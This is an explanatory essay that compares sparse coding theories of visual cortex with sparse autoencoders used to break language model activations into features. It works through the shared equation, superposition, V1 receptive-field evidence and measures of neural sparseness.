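# Sparse Coding in the Brain and What It Implies for Decomposing Language Models into Features

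## Sparse codes in brains and in language models: the common model and four separate claims

Sparse coding represents each item with a small group of active units from a large population, using a different group for each item. The physiologist Horace Barlow developed the idea in neuroscience in the 1960s and 1970s to describe how the brain represents sensory information. Since 2023, AI researchers have used mathematics from this line of research to break down the internal activity of large language models. Their main tool, the sparse autoencoder, is based on the same equation as a well-known 1996 model of the visual cortex. But the equation's symbols stand for different things in the two fields, and "sparse coding" covers several claims, some much better supported than others.

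### Firing rates, activation vectors and unreadable units

A neuron communicates by brief electrical pulses called spikes. Its firing rate is the number of spikes per second, which experimenters measure by counting spikes in a window of time. In sensory areas, they also look for the neuron's receptive field, the stimulus pattern that drives it.

A single neuron's firing rate seldom identifies what an animal is looking at, so neuroscientists describe the code of a whole population. In the encyclopedia article *Sparse coding*, Foldiak and Endres (2008) sort such codes by the share of neurons that are strongly active at once. In a local code, each item has its own neuron, so a hundred on-or-off neurons can represent a hundred items. In a dense code, about half the neurons are active for any item. A hundred neurons then have 2¹⁰⁰ possible patterns, but telling the patterns apart requires reading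 nearly all the neurons. A sparse code is between these extremes. With five of a hundred neurons active, there are still about 75 million patterns, and a single layer of downstream neurons can learn to read them much more easily than dense ones.

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, the model holds an activation vector for every token, which is a list of usually several thousand numbers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the main vector, the residual stream, as a running sum. Each layer adds the outputs of its attention module, which moves information between tokens, and its multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at one token. A single number in the vector is the nearest thing to a neuron's firing rate, although it can be negative.

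Neuroscientists and interpretability researchers would both like each unit to represent one thing. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, who studied visual features in artificial and biological networks, note that single neurons often represent one intuitive feature, but many show mixed selectivity, meaning they represent several unrelated features. Interpretability researchers call such units polysemantic.

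A unit may be polysemantic only because of the coordinates used to describe the activations. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) give the example of two features that lie along the axes of two neurons. After a 45-degree rotation, each neuron responds to both features, but the feature directions are still perpendicular and the reverse rotation restores the original arrangement. No operation in the residual stream favours the axes of the individual numbers, so there is little reason to expect features to line up with them. An MLP applies a nonlinear function to each number separately, which makes its units better candidates for interpreting individually.

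### The equation and a small example

The model common to both fields is

x = Da + e

Here x is a list of m numbers, D is a dictionary with m rows and n columns, and a is a list of n coefficients. Each column of D is a dictionary element, a fixed pattern, and Da is the sum of these patterns, each weighted by its coefficient. The residual e is the part of x that the sum does not reproduce. The dictionary is overcomplete, meaning that n is larger than m, and a is sparse, meaning that nearly all its entries are zero for any given x. With an overcomplete dictionary, infinitely many lists of coefficients could fit the same x, and sparseness gives a reason to prefer one of them.

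For example, suppose that coefficients can't be negative and that three elements of length one lie in a plane at 120 degrees to each other: d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). The coefficients (2, 0, 0) reproduce x = (2, 0) exactly, and so do (3, 1, 1) and (12, 10, 10). The three elements sum to zero, so adding the same amount to every coefficient leaves x unchanged. The coefficients add up to 2, 5 and 32 respectively, so a penalty on their sum picks out (2, 0, 0), which has one active element.

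The simplest way to find the coefficients is to take the dot product of x with each element, which here gives 2, −1 and −1. The two negative numbers are interference from d₁, which overlaps with the other elements. Setting negative numbers to zero (ReLU) leaves the correct answer. Shi and colleagues point out that this works at any strength as long as only one element is active, but it can fail when two are. If the true coefficients are (2, 1, 0), then x = (1.5, 0.87), the dot products are 1.5, 0 and −1.5, and ReLU misses d₂. Searching for the exact fit with the smallest sum of coefficients still gives (2, 1, 0). If all three elements are equally active, x is zero, and no method can distinguish that from an input with no active elements.

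Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, the 1996 model of visual cortex, carried out such a search for every image, with a cost that combined reconstruction error and a penalty on spread-out activity. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) replaces the search with one pass through a small network, at some loss of accuracy. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) gives a compact version, which in the notation above is:

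- encoder: a = ReLU(Wx + b)
- decoder: x̂ = Da = a₁d₁ + … + aₙdₙ
- training loss: ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|a₁| + … + |aₙ|)

Training adjusts the encoder weights W, the offsets b and the dictionary D together. The first term of the loss penalizes reconstruction error, and the second penalizes activity, scaled by a factor λ that the researcher chooses. Barez and colleagues explain why the second term uses the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. Ideally it would count the nonzero coefficients, but that count has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent can't use it. They also explain why training usually holds each dictionary element at length one. Without this constraint, the network could shrink all its coefficients and lengthen the elements to compensate, which would reduce the penalty without setting any coefficient to zero.

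A latent is one coefficient of an SAE together with its dictionary element. A feature is a component that the language model itself is supposed to represent. Much of the argument over SAEs is about whether latents correspond to features, which is an empirical question.

### The superposition hypothesis

An overcomplete dictionary suits a language model only if the model has more features than its activation vector has dimensions. Nelson Elhage and colleagues proposed in 2022, based on small trained networks, that it does. Under their superposition hypothesis, the network represents features with overlapping directions. This can work because few features are active together. Shi and colleagues work through the smallest possible case, in which two features, each either 0 or 1, share a single number h = f₁ − f₂. A positive h means that f₁ is on, a negative h means that f₂ is on, and the scheme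 fails only when both are on and cancel out. If each is on 1% of the time, independently, this happens on average once in 10,000 inputs. A decoder with a ReLU then accounts for about 99% of the variance of each feature, while the best linear decoder accounts for half at any level of sparsity. Storing one feature perfectly and dropping the other would give fifty times the ReLU decoder's expected squared error. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, prove upper and lower bounds on the reconstruction loss in networks of this general kind, and the bounds are tight when features are very sparse.

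Toy cases show that superposition can be advantageous. Evidence that large networks add features together is more indirect. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) compared an image-processing network's response to a picture of an elephant and a pink ball with the sum of its responses to each alone. The sum was a good approximation, and across ten such examples the effect was statistically significant in the network's representation but absent in the raw pixels. Ten examples from a vision model are only modest evidence for a general law. Simple addition also loses information, as they acknowledge, because the parts of "a blue triangle and a red square" and "a blue square and a red triangle" have the same sum.

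Barez and colleagues treat superposition in language models as a hypothesis that is not yet established. Polysemantic neurons can arise even when a network has enough neurons for all its features, and dictionary methods can find interpretable components where there is no superposition. Finding such components is therefore weak evidence for superposition.

### Which quantity the researcher records

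The two fields differ most in what the researcher records. In Olshausen and Field's model, x is a patch of a photograph and the coefficients are the responses of model neurons, which they compared with simple cells in the primary visual cortex. If the theory is right, an electrode in the cortex would record one of the coefficients directly. In a language model, the researcher records the activation x, which is the mixture, and has to infer the coefficients.

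| Symbol | Theory of visual cortex | SAE on a language model |
|---|---|---|
| x | Pixel values of an image patch | Recorded activation vector at one token |
| D | Image patterns, comparable to receptive fields | Directions in activation space |
| a | Responses of neurons, open to recording | Coefficients that the analyst infers |
| e | Part of the image that the code misses | Part of the activation that the SAE fails to rebuild |

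A neuroscientist who finds that few cortical neurons respond to a natural scene has measured something about *a*, whereas someone who finds that few SAE latents respond to a token has measured a fitted model whose training penalised activity. The activation vector itself need not be sparse, and Barez and colleagues state that sparsity in this setting refers to the features, not the hidden state. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a survey of what neuroscience might offer AI safety, interprets the work on superposition and sparse coding as suggesting that representations are denser and more tangled in artificial networks than in brains.

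Klindt and colleagues apply the language-model picture to brains as well. They treat recorded neural activity as a mixture of a larger number of hidden variables, whereas Olshausen and Field treat each neuron's activity as a coefficient. Neurons with mixed selectivity are expected if activity is a mixture, but they would count against Olshausen and Field's theory, or at least need explaining.

### Four claims

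Writers on sparse coding often fail to distinguish four claims. The activity claim is that only a small share of units is active at a time. The objective claim is that evolution or learning shaped the system to make its activity sparse. The recovery claim is that fitting a sparse dictionary to the data finds the components that generated it. The use claim is that later stages of the system take those components as input and compute with them.

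The activity claim can refer to two kinds of sparseness. Lifetime sparseness is the degree to which one unit's activity is concentrated on a few stimuli, and population sparseness is the degree to which the response to one stimulus is concentrated in a few units. If a thousand neurons stay silent for 99 out of 100 stimuli and all fire for the last, each neuron has high lifetime sparseness, but the response to the last stimulus has low population sparseness because it involves every neuron. Foldiak and Endres use such perfectly correlated units to show that selective units do not guarantee a sparse code.

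A system can develop sparse activity without being optimised for sparseness. Bricken (2025), in *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks*, a Harvard thesis, found that adding noise during training was enough to push artificial networks towards sparse activity. Graham, in *What Sparseness Means for Brains, AI, and Learning*, argues more broadly that natural environments have sparse structure, so a system that learns almost any task from natural inputs will tend to become sparse. He is a proponent of sparse coding and thinks that brains do aim for sparseness among other goals, though perhaps without fully optimising it. But his argument weakens the inference from sparse activity to a sparseness objective, because learning from natural inputs could also produce that activity.

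A sparseness objective, in turn, does not guarantee recovery. Suppose the world contains two components, (1, 0) and (0, 1), which always occur together in equal strength, so that all the data lie on the diagonal. A system that minimises a sparseness penalty does best with a single diagonal element, which needs one active coefficient instead of two and lowers the penalty from 2 to about 1.41. An analyst who fits a sparse dictionary to the data will find the merged element and neither of the originals, even though the dictionary fully meets the objective.

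Olshausen and Field tested their algorithm on artificial images built from known sparse components, and it recovered those components even when they overlapped. Trained language models have no known set of components to check against, so researchers use indirect scores, such as how well a verbal description of a latent predicts when it will be active. Shi and colleagues report that SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting points during training scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several such evaluations. A dictionary can therefore score well even if it has learned very little about the model.

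An analyst can also recover a feature that the model does not use. If the next layer in the earlier example of three elements in the plane has a single unit with weights (0.87, −0.5), that unit responds 0.87 to d₁, −0.87 to d₂ and zero to d₃. An analyst might recover all three elements exactly, but d₃ would still have no effect downstream. The six-level scale that Shi and colleagues propose for claims about features separates identifying the directions from causal deployment, which requires an intervention on the feature that changes behaviour through the claimed pathway. The levels are not cumulative, because a later layer may use a feature without reconstructing its value as accurately as a decoder would have to.

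### Energy, sampling and intervention

*Sparse coding of sensory inputs* (Olshausen and Field, 2004) lists four possible advantages of a sparse code: it saves energy, increases memory capacity, makes the structure in natural signals explicit and is easier for later stages to read out. Graham argues that brains do not have enough energy to keep more than a small fraction of their neurons active at once. This makes sparse activity in brains harder to interpret, because limited energy could produce it even if a sparse code had no other advantage. An ordinary language model has no comparable limit, since the hardware carries out the same multiplications whether an activation is large or zero. Mixture-of-experts models are a partial exception because they are designed to run only some of their blocks for each token. Without an energy limit, any sparseness in a language model's features has to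 come from the data or from the way training packs features into a limited space.

Neuroscientists also see very little of the system they study. According to *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, recordings of nearly every neuron exist only for the worm *C. elegans* and the zebrafish, while the largest recordings in mice cover up to a million neurons at once. Cortical responses are also noisy, so estimating a firing rate from a single trial requires a statistical model. By contrast, the essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) notes that a researcher with an artificial network can record every unit's response to millions of inputs without noise, and can return later to the same unit and find it unchanged. Measures of population sparseness depend on which neurons the experimenter samples, but this problem does not arise when every unit is recorded.

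Researchers can also intervene much more freely in a language model than in a brain. Neuroscientists can use light to switch genetically modified neurons on or off (optogenetics), but methods for controlling many chosen neurons in a pattern are not widely used. In a language model, a researcher can set any activation to any value, or replace the activity at one token with activity from another, and then rerun the same input. Other laboratories can repeat the experiment on the same model, whereas no two brains have the same neurons. However, *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) notes that some models are available only through an interface that returns their outputs, so outside researchers cannot probe their internals.

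These advantages help most in testing the use claim, which researchers can do in a model by changing a component and watching the output. They help much less with the recovery claim, because a researcher who has every activation and weight of a language model has x in full but still has to estimate both D and a.

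## Why a sparse code for natural images resembles visual cortex

Sparse coding owes much of its standing in neuroscience to a 1996 result. Olshausen and Field's algorithm, trained only on photographs, learned a dictionary whose elements look like the receptive fields of neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first area of cortex to process input from the eyes. The idea behind it began in 1961 with a theory of economical coding, in which sparse activity was a by-product.

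### Barlow: from economy to explicit structure

In *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages*, Barlow (1961) proposed that the relays along a sensory pathway recode incoming messages to remove redundancy while losing little information. In information theory, redundancy is 1 − H/C, where C is the most information a channel can carry per second and H is the amount it does carry. Barlow assumed that a nerve fibre either fires or stays silent in each short interval, and that a relay can vary only the average number of impulses. Under these assumptions, a relay reduces redundancy by lowering that average, which it does by giving the most common messages the patterns with the fewest impulses.

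Barlow's example has two input fibres, A and B, and two output fibres, X and Y. Suppose, for illustration, that neither input fires in 90% of intervals, both fire in 6%, A fires alone in 3.9% and B fires alone in 0.1%. The relay represents the most common input, silence, by silence in both outputs, and the rarest, B alone, by firing both X and Y. It can represent A alone by firing only X, and both inputs together by firing only Y. Over a hundred intervals the inputs carry 16 impulses and the outputs about 10, yet the outputs still determine the inputs exactly. X now fires whenever exactly one input is active, a relation between the inputs that neither signals alone. He concluded that neurons deeper in a sensory pathway might respond to features that look complicated in physical terms.

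He also noted that sensory cortex has far more cells than incoming fibres, and that more cells can carry the same information with fewer impulses in total. From this he speculated, partly for amusement, that a few active cells, or even one, might represent a whole scene at the highest level. In 1972 he developed this idea into the principle that sensory systems represent the stimulus as completely as possible with as few active neurons as possible.

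In *Redundancy reduction revisited* (2001), Barlow withdrew part of his original argument. The two human optic nerves together contain just over two million fibres, while V1 alone has about a billion neurons. Capacity probably grows along the pathway, and since recoding can't create information, redundancy must grow too. A fully compressed code would also be bad to learn from, because it keeps many neurons active at once. To estimate how often an event occurs, a brain needs units that are active for that event and for little else. In a simple model that Barlow developed with Tony Gardner-Medwin, counting R different inputs reliably takes about R units, although log₂R on-or-off units are enough to give each input a distinct label. A thousand inputs would therefore take about a thousand units to count, but only ten to label. Barlow still thought that the brain must discover the statistical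 structure of its input, but he now held that a good code makes that structure explicit, even if that takes more neurons.

### Field: natural images have heavy-tailed filter responses

Whether a code is sparse depends on the images as well as the code. Field (1987), in *Relations between the statistics of natural images and the response properties of cortical cells*, illustrated this with two artificial images of 65,536 pixels each. In the first, a scatter of dots, only 1% of the pixels are nonzero, but describing it as a sum of sine waves takes nearly all the available waves. The second is a sum of ten striped gratings, so ten waves describe it completely, while describing it pixel by pixel takes most of the pixels.

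Natural scenes fall between these cases. Field photographed six of them in England and Greece, avoiding buildings and roads, and coded the photographs with banks of filters called Gabor functions, which are patches of stripes that fade out towards the edges. Physiologists already used these functions to describe simple cells, the V1 neurons that respond to a bar or edge at a particular place and angle. He kept the number of filters constant and varied their bandwidth, the range of stripe widths to which each filter responds. Filters with narrower bandwidths are larger and have more stripes. With one possible exception, the most active few per cent of filters captured the most variance in the photographs when the bandwidth was between 0.5 and 1.5 octaves, where an octave is a doubling of frequency. Simple cells have bandwidths of about 1.5 octaves. Field did not present this as proof, because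 six photographs were too few.

In *What Is the Goal of Sensory Coding?* (1994), Field separated two goals that earlier work had often merged. A compact code describes images with as few units as possible, whereas a sparse distributed code doesn't reduce the number of units but has only a few respond strongly to any one image. He proposed identifying a sparse code by the high kurtosis of its responses. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of a response's deviation from its mean, divided by the square of its variance. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. A response that is zero except in a fraction p of images, where it is equally often +1 or −1, has a kurtosis of 1/p, so rare, strong responses give high values. Across 55 natural scenes, filter responses had the highest kurtosis when the filters had the bandwidths of cortical cells.

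These measurements showed that cortex-like filters respond sparsely to natural images. But Field had chosen the family of filters in advance, so the measurements could not show that optimizing for sparseness alone would produce such filters.

### The Olshausen and Field algorithm

The obvious method for learning filters was principal components analysis, which finds perpendicular directions of greatest variance and yields a compact code. Olshausen and Field applied it to patches of 8 by 8 pixels, and nearly all the patterns it found stretched across the whole patch and resembled no known cortical receptive field. Images with randomised phases, which scramble edges but preserve the balance of coarse and fine detail, gave components that looked identical. Principal components reflect only correlations between pairs of pixels, so they miss the relations among many pixels that make up an edge.

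Their own method minimises a cost which, in the notation of the previous section, is

E = ‖x − Da‖² + λ Σᵢ S(aᵢ/σ)

The two terms have the same roles as in the SAE loss, and σ sets the scale of the coefficients. For the same sum of squares, the penalty is larger when activity is spread over many coefficients than when it is concentrated in a few. With S(u) = log(1 + u²) and σ = 1, the penalty is 0.69 for the coefficients (1, 0) and 0.81 for (0.71, 0.71). Using −exp(−u²) or |u| for S gave similar results, and sparse autoencoders later adopted |u|. The penalty can also be interpreted as the negative logarithm of a prior probability under which the coefficients are independent and each has a distribution with a sharp peak at zero and heavy tails.

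For each image, the algorithm first holds the dictionary fixed and finds the coefficients. Each coefficient follows the equation

daᵢ/dt = bᵢ − Σⱼ Cᵢⱼaⱼ − (λ/σ) S′(aᵢ/σ)

until it settles. Here bᵢ is the dot product of element i with the image, and Cᵢⱼ is the dot product of elements i and j. The first two terms together measure how well element i matches the part of the image that the current coefficients fail to reproduce. The last term pulls the coefficient towards zero. If two elements overlap, activity in one reduces the drive to the other, so the elements compete to describe the same piece of image. In the actual simulations a faster numerical method, conjugate gradient, did this minimisation and stopped once the cost was changing by less than 1%.

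The algorithm then holds the coefficients fixed and adjusts the dictionary by gradient descent on the same cost. Only the reconstruction term depends directly on the dictionary, so each element changes by

Δdᵢ = η⟨aᵢ(x − Da)⟩

where η is a small step size and the brackets denote an average over images. An element moves towards whatever the dictionary left out of the images in which that element was active. One with a coefficient of 2 moves twice as far as one with a coefficient of 1, and an inactive element stays where it is.

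SAE training fixes the length of each element at one so that the network can't reduce the penalty just by lengthening the elements and shrinking their coefficients. Olshausen and Field instead adjusted each length slowly so that all the coefficients kept the same variance.

Olshausen and Field trained a dictionary of 192 elements on 16-by-16-pixel patches from ten photographs of the American northwest. They first filtered the photographs to boost fine detail, because coarse patterns account for most of the variance in natural scenes and would otherwise dominate the reconstruction error. They updated the dictionary after every 100 patches, and it stabilised after about 4,000 updates.

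Nearly all the elements became localised, oriented and band-pass, meaning that each occupied a small part of the patch, had a preferred angle and responded to a limited range of stripe widths. The exceptions were a few coarse patterns that extended across the patch. An element is the pattern a unit adds to the reconstruction, which can differ from the unit's receptive field, the pattern that drives it. Olshausen and Field therefore mapped the model's receptive fields as a physiologist might, by presenting spots at every position, and found shapes close to those of the elements. The elements were somewhat more narrowly tuned than simple cells, with an average bandwidth of 1.1 octaves against about 1.5, and somewhat less elongated, with an average length-to-width ratio of 1.3 against about 2, though both measures varied widely.

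Training raised the kurtosis of the coefficients from 7.0 to 20, with a reconstruction error of 10% of the image variance. Before training, the dictionary consisted of random patterns, but its coefficients already had a much heavier tail than a bell curve because the search for coefficients pushes most of them towards zero. Sparse coefficients alone are therefore poor evidence that a dictionary has captured anything.

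The 1996 dictionary had fewer elements than the patch had pixels. *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (Olshausen and Field, 1997) used overcomplete dictionaries, which have more elements than pixels. These are closer to the anatomy of V1 and later mattered for language models.

### The range of shapes in real receptive fields

The first comparison used averages over a population, but the receptive fields of real simple cells vary more than those in the early models. Dario Ringach's measurements in macaque monkeys, published in 2002, made this clear. Some fields are small blobs with no preferred angle, some are Gabor-like with several stripes, and others are long edge detectors. In 2007, Martin Rehn and Friedrich Sommer addressed the mismatch with a model that penalises the number of active units rather than the sum of their activity. *A Sparse Coding Model with Synaptically Local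 Plasticity and Spiking Neurons* (Zylberberg, Murphy and DeWeese, 2011) describes it as the first sparse coding model whose learned fields agreed quantitatively with measured ones. The paper adds that dictionaries with about four times as many elements as pixels show a similar variety under the older penalty. Changing the penalty or enlarging the dictionary can each fix the mismatch, so the shapes of the fields don't show which change, if either, corresponds to something in cortex.

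A second difficulty was that parts of the original model were biologically implausible. The dictionary update changes each connection using the residual, which depends on the activity and connections of every other unit, and a synapse in the brain is unlikely to have that information. The model also let coefficients be negative, although a neuron cannot fire fewer than zero spikes. Patrik Hoyer dealt with the sign problem by requiring both inputs and activity to be nonnegative, as Beyeler, Rounds and colleagues (2019) describe in *Neural correlates of sparse coding and dimensionality reduction*. Separate input channels then carry light and dark signals, as they do on the way to V1.

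Zylberberg and colleagues built a network called SAILnet to address the problem of locality. Its 1,536 units receive patches of 256 pixels, and each unit accumulates input until it crosses a threshold and emits a spike. Three rules govern learning:

- A connection from a pixel to a unit changes according to the activity at its two ends and its own current strength.
- Inhibitory connections between units adjust until the units' activity is uncorrelated.
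- Each unit shifts its threshold to keep its average firing rate near a low target.

None of these rules needs information from elsewhere in the network. Zylberberg and colleagues proved that the first rule approximates the nonlocal update of the earlier models when activity is sparse and uncorrelated. This is another possible reason for brains to keep activity sparse, since sparse activity allows local learning to approximate that update without global information.

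After training on natural images, SAILnet had receptive fields of all three classes of shape. To compare them with those in macaque V1, Zylberberg and colleagues fitted Gabor functions to both sets of fields and plotted their widths and lengths, measured in cycles of the stripes. The model's fields covered the whole region of the plot that the macaque fields occupied. This is a better test than visual resemblance, but the fitting procedure converged for only 116 of the 250 macaque fields, and covering the region doesn't show that the model reproduces how common each shape is.

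### Animals with abnormal visual experience

Because all of these models learn from ordinary scenes, their results don't rule out that evolution fixed the oriented fields for reasons unrelated to sparseness. A more demanding test is to change the input and see whether the model and the animal change in the same way. Hunt, Dayan and Goodhill (2013) ran this test in *Sparse Coding Can Predict Primary Visual Cortex Receptive Field Changes*, using six conditions in which experimenters had raised cats. They filtered pairs of images, one for each eye, to imitate what the cats saw, and trained three kinds of model on them.

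| Rearing condition | Visual input | Main change in V1 |
|---|---|---|
| Stripe | One orientation in both eyes | More neurons prefer that orientation |
| Orthogonal | Horizontal in one eye, vertical in the other | Fewer neurons respond to both eyes, and each eye's neurons favour its own orientation |
| Monocular | One eye covered | Most neurons respond only to the open eye |
| Alternating | One eye open at a time, in turn | Most neurons respond to one eye, with both eyes equally represented |
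| Partial monocular | One eye covered most of the time | Both eyes recover, but few neurons respond to both |
| Strabismus | The eyes point in different directions | Few neurons respond to both eyes, with normal orientation preferences |

All three models reproduced every change at least qualitatively. The merged elements described in the previous section can account for the results for the two eyes. When both eyes see the same edge, one element that spans both eyes can replace two separate ones, which makes the code sparser. Misaligned eyes, or eyes that open in turn, receive patterns that seldom coincide, so merged elements lose this advantage.

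The models mostly reproduced published results, some of which vary too widely to test the models strictly. One imaging study of stripe-reared cats found about 60% more cortical area devoted to the experienced orientation, while another group, using goggles, found a three- to sixfold over-representation. Hunt and colleagues therefore proposed rearing animals with visual noise that is even sparser than natural scenes. The models predict that these animals would develop highly localised receptive fields quite unlike normal ones, even if they also saw some natural scenes.

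The rearing results connect receptive fields to the statistics of the input much more directly than resemblance does, but they don't show that visual experience creates the fields. Kittens have some receptive field structure before their eyes open, as do animals reared in darkness, so experience at least partly reshapes an existing arrangement.

### Other routes to the same filters

The three models in the rearing study were a product of experts, k-means clustering and independent component analysis (ICA). A product of experts assigns probabilities to images by multiplying the outputs of many simple filters. K-means assigns each patch to the nearest of a set of templates, and ICA looks for filters whose outputs are as independent as possible. Hunt and colleagues chose three methods to show that the result didn't depend on the details of one algorithm. But because the methods agree, we can't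 tell from the data whether cortex minimises Olshausen and Field's objective function in particular.

It is debatable how far these methods are rivals. If a dictionary has as many elements as the data has dimensions and there is no noise, ICA with a heavy-tailed prior is the same model as sparse coding. K-means can be seen as an extreme case in which only one element is active. Olshausen and Field listed several existing algorithms that seemed able to produce similar results, and remarked that oriented elements are unsurprising because natural images contain localised, oriented structure. An algorithm that is sensitive to more than pairwise correlations, for whatever reason, is likely to find edges.

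Even the benefit of oriented filters is in doubt. Jan Eichhorn, Fabian Sinz and Matthias Bethge reported in 2009 that orientation selectivity makes the coding of natural images only slightly more efficient. In *Deep convolutional models improve predictions of macaque V1 responses to natural images* (2019), Cadena, Denfield, Bethge and colleagues still considered the advantage of simple oriented filters over the retina's round filters unclear. Olshausen and Field reported that training reduced the entropy of the coefficients from 4.6 to 4.0 bits, but their baseline was a dictionary of random patterns, so the result is little evidence of how oriented filters compare with round ones. If the gain is small, efficient coding is a weak explanation of why V1 has oriented cells.

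Cadena and colleagues also judged models by how well they predicted a neuron's response to new images, rather than by the shapes of their filters. They recorded from V1 in two awake macaques that viewed 1,450 natural images and synthetic textures derived from them, each for 60 milliseconds. They kept the 166 neurons that responded most consistently and scored each model by the share of explainable variance it predicted, which excludes random variation between repeated presentations of the same image.

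| Model of V1 responses | Explainable variance predicted |
|---|---|
| One linear filter per neuron, followed by a simple nonlinearity | 16.3% |
| Hand-built bank of Gabor filters with energy terms | 45.6% |
| Three-layer network fitted to the neurons | 49.8% |
| Fifth layer of VGG-19, a network for classifying objects | 51.6% |

The earlier studies compared the shapes of single filters, but a single filter predicts a neuron's responses to natural images poorly. The best predictor was the fifth layer of a network trained to name the object in a photograph rather than to produce a sparse code. The network's first layer did much worse, explaining only 31% of the explainable variance, so a good account of V1 seems to need several nonlinear steps. However, the fifth layer beat the Gabor bank by only six percentage points and left nearly half of the explainable variance unexplained.

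Sparse coding was not among the models in this comparison. Cadena and colleagues point out that researchers had judged it only by how closely its elements resembled Gabor filters, and had not yet built it into a model that predicts V1 responses to natural images. They name overcomplete sparse coding as a candidate for the missing nonlinearity, because competition between elements makes each coefficient depend on the others. Their results count against the idea that V1 is a bank of linear filters, but do not show whether a full sparse coding model would do better.

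Beyeler and colleagues also separate the theory from the claim that V1 activity is sparse. Sparse coding of images produces V1-like filters, but recordings suggest that V1 activity may be less sparse than the theory's proponents had supposed.

### Readable latents as evidence of the same kind

The first readable SAE latents played a similar role in research on language models. In 2023 Trenton Bricken and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic fitted SAEs to a one-layer language model, and Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues fitted them to small open models. In 2024 Adly Templeton and colleagues, also at Anthropic, fitted them to a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet, using dictionaries of up to 34 million latents. All three groups found many latents active on things a person could name, such as Arabic script or mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge.

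Neither the SAE loss nor Olshausen and Field's cost function includes a term for meaning or for resemblance to neurons. In both cases, optimising for sparse descriptions produced components that specialists recognised. This is good evidence that the data have structure that sparse dictionaries can capture and that simpler descriptions, such as single units or principal components, tend to miss.

The evidence from vision was stronger than the evidence from language models in one respect, because physiologists had measured simple cells long before 1996. Modellers could compare the bandwidths and shapes of their learned features with these independent measurements, and doing so exposed errors that led to better models. Nobody has comparable measurements of a language model's features. Researchers judge latents by verbal descriptions, which are a looser standard than a bandwidth in octaves.

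Features found in language models also have rival explanations. A sparse method may find a feature for Arabic script simply because the text contains Arabic script, just as it may find edges because photographs contain them. This could happen with any representation that preserves enough of its input, whether or not the network has learned to represent the feature. Researchers can test for this by fitting sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to networks with random weights, a control that belongs with the discussion of random wiring in olfaction and the cerebellum.

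Readability gives the recovery claim some support but does not establish it, because several different dictionaries may all be readable. It is not direct evidence for or against the objective claim or the use claim. Templeton and colleagues came closer to testing the use claim by amplifying latents and observing changes in the model's output.

By 2026, researchers could use several open collections of SAEs, including Gemma Scope, Gemma Scope 2, Llama Scope and Qwen-Scope. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a suite for three of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with up to 8 billion parameters. For the two smaller models, the suite has SAEs at every layer for the residual stream, the MLP output and the attention output. The dictionaries for the smallest model have about 16,000 or 65,000 latents each. That model has 28 layers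 with three sites per layer, so a full set of the larger dictionaries has about 5.5 million latents. Many of them probably duplicate one another, because neighbouring layers of the residual stream share much of their content.

Like Rehn and Sommer's model of V1, the SAEs in this suite penalise the number of active latents. An approximate gradient makes it possible to train on this count. For these SAEs, He and colleagues chose a target of 80 or 160 active latents per token, which is about 0.1% or 0.2% of the latents in the larger dictionary.

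They also run a test that early work on V1 lacked, replacing the model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measuring how much worse the model predicts text. Raising the target from 80 to 160 made little difference to the share of activation variance that the SAEs reproduced, but it generally improved the model's predictions. The sparser dictionaries therefore omitted some parts of the activations that accounted for little variance but still affected the predictions.

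## Whether cortical activity is sparse, and whether cortex is optimised to make it so

Sparse coding models resemble V1 in the shapes of their receptive fields, but a neuron with the right receptive field could still be active most of the time. Two further claims therefore need their own evidence. The activity claim is that few cortical neurons respond at once, and the objective claim is that evolution or learning shaped cortex to keep that number low. Physiologists have tested both by recording from V1 while animals watched natural scenes. The recordings mostly support the activity claim, though how strongly depends on the measure of sparseness and on which neurons the method can detect. The evidence for the objective claim is much weaker.

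### Measures of sparseness

Most studies use an index that Treves and Rolls introduced in 1991, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. For n firing rates r₁, …, rₙ it is

S = [1 − (Σrᵢ/n)² / (Σrᵢ²/n)] / (1 − 1/n)

The inner fraction divides the square of the average rate by the average of the squared rates. It equals 1 when all the rates are the same, which makes S equal to 0, and it falls to 1/n when only one rate is nonzero, which makes S equal to 1. S measures lifetime sparseness when the rates are one neuron's responses to n stimuli, and population sparseness when they are the responses of n neurons to one stimulus.

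Multiplying every rate by the same number leaves the index unchanged, but adding the same number to every rate lowers it. Four neurons with rates of 8, 0, 0 and 0 have a population sparseness index of 1. If background firing adds 2 to each rate, the rates become 10, 2, 2 and 2, and the index drops to 0.57. A large set of rates with an exponential distribution, which falls off by a constant factor with each equal step up in rate, has an index of 0.5.

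Activity sparseness is the share of neurons whose response stays below a chosen threshold, so a value of 0.95 means 5% of neurons are active. Berkes, White and Fiser (2009) used it alongside the other two measures in *No evidence for active sparsification in the visual cortex*. They considered it the most intuitive of the three, but less sensitive than the Treves–Rolls index because it ignores how strongly each active neuron responds.

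Lifetime and population sparseness can disagree completely, as in this example with four neurons and four images:

| Firing rates | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Lifetime sparseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Neuron B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Neuron C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Neuron D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Population sparseness | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 | |

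Only one neuron responds strongly to each image, so population sparseness is high. But it is always the same neuron, so lifetime sparseness is zero and the responses don't distinguish the images. Berkes and colleagues divided each neuron's rate by its root-mean-square rate over time before computing population sparseness, so that a neuron that always fires strongly, like A, wouldn't inflate the result. In the table, this correction would reduce population sparseness to zero.

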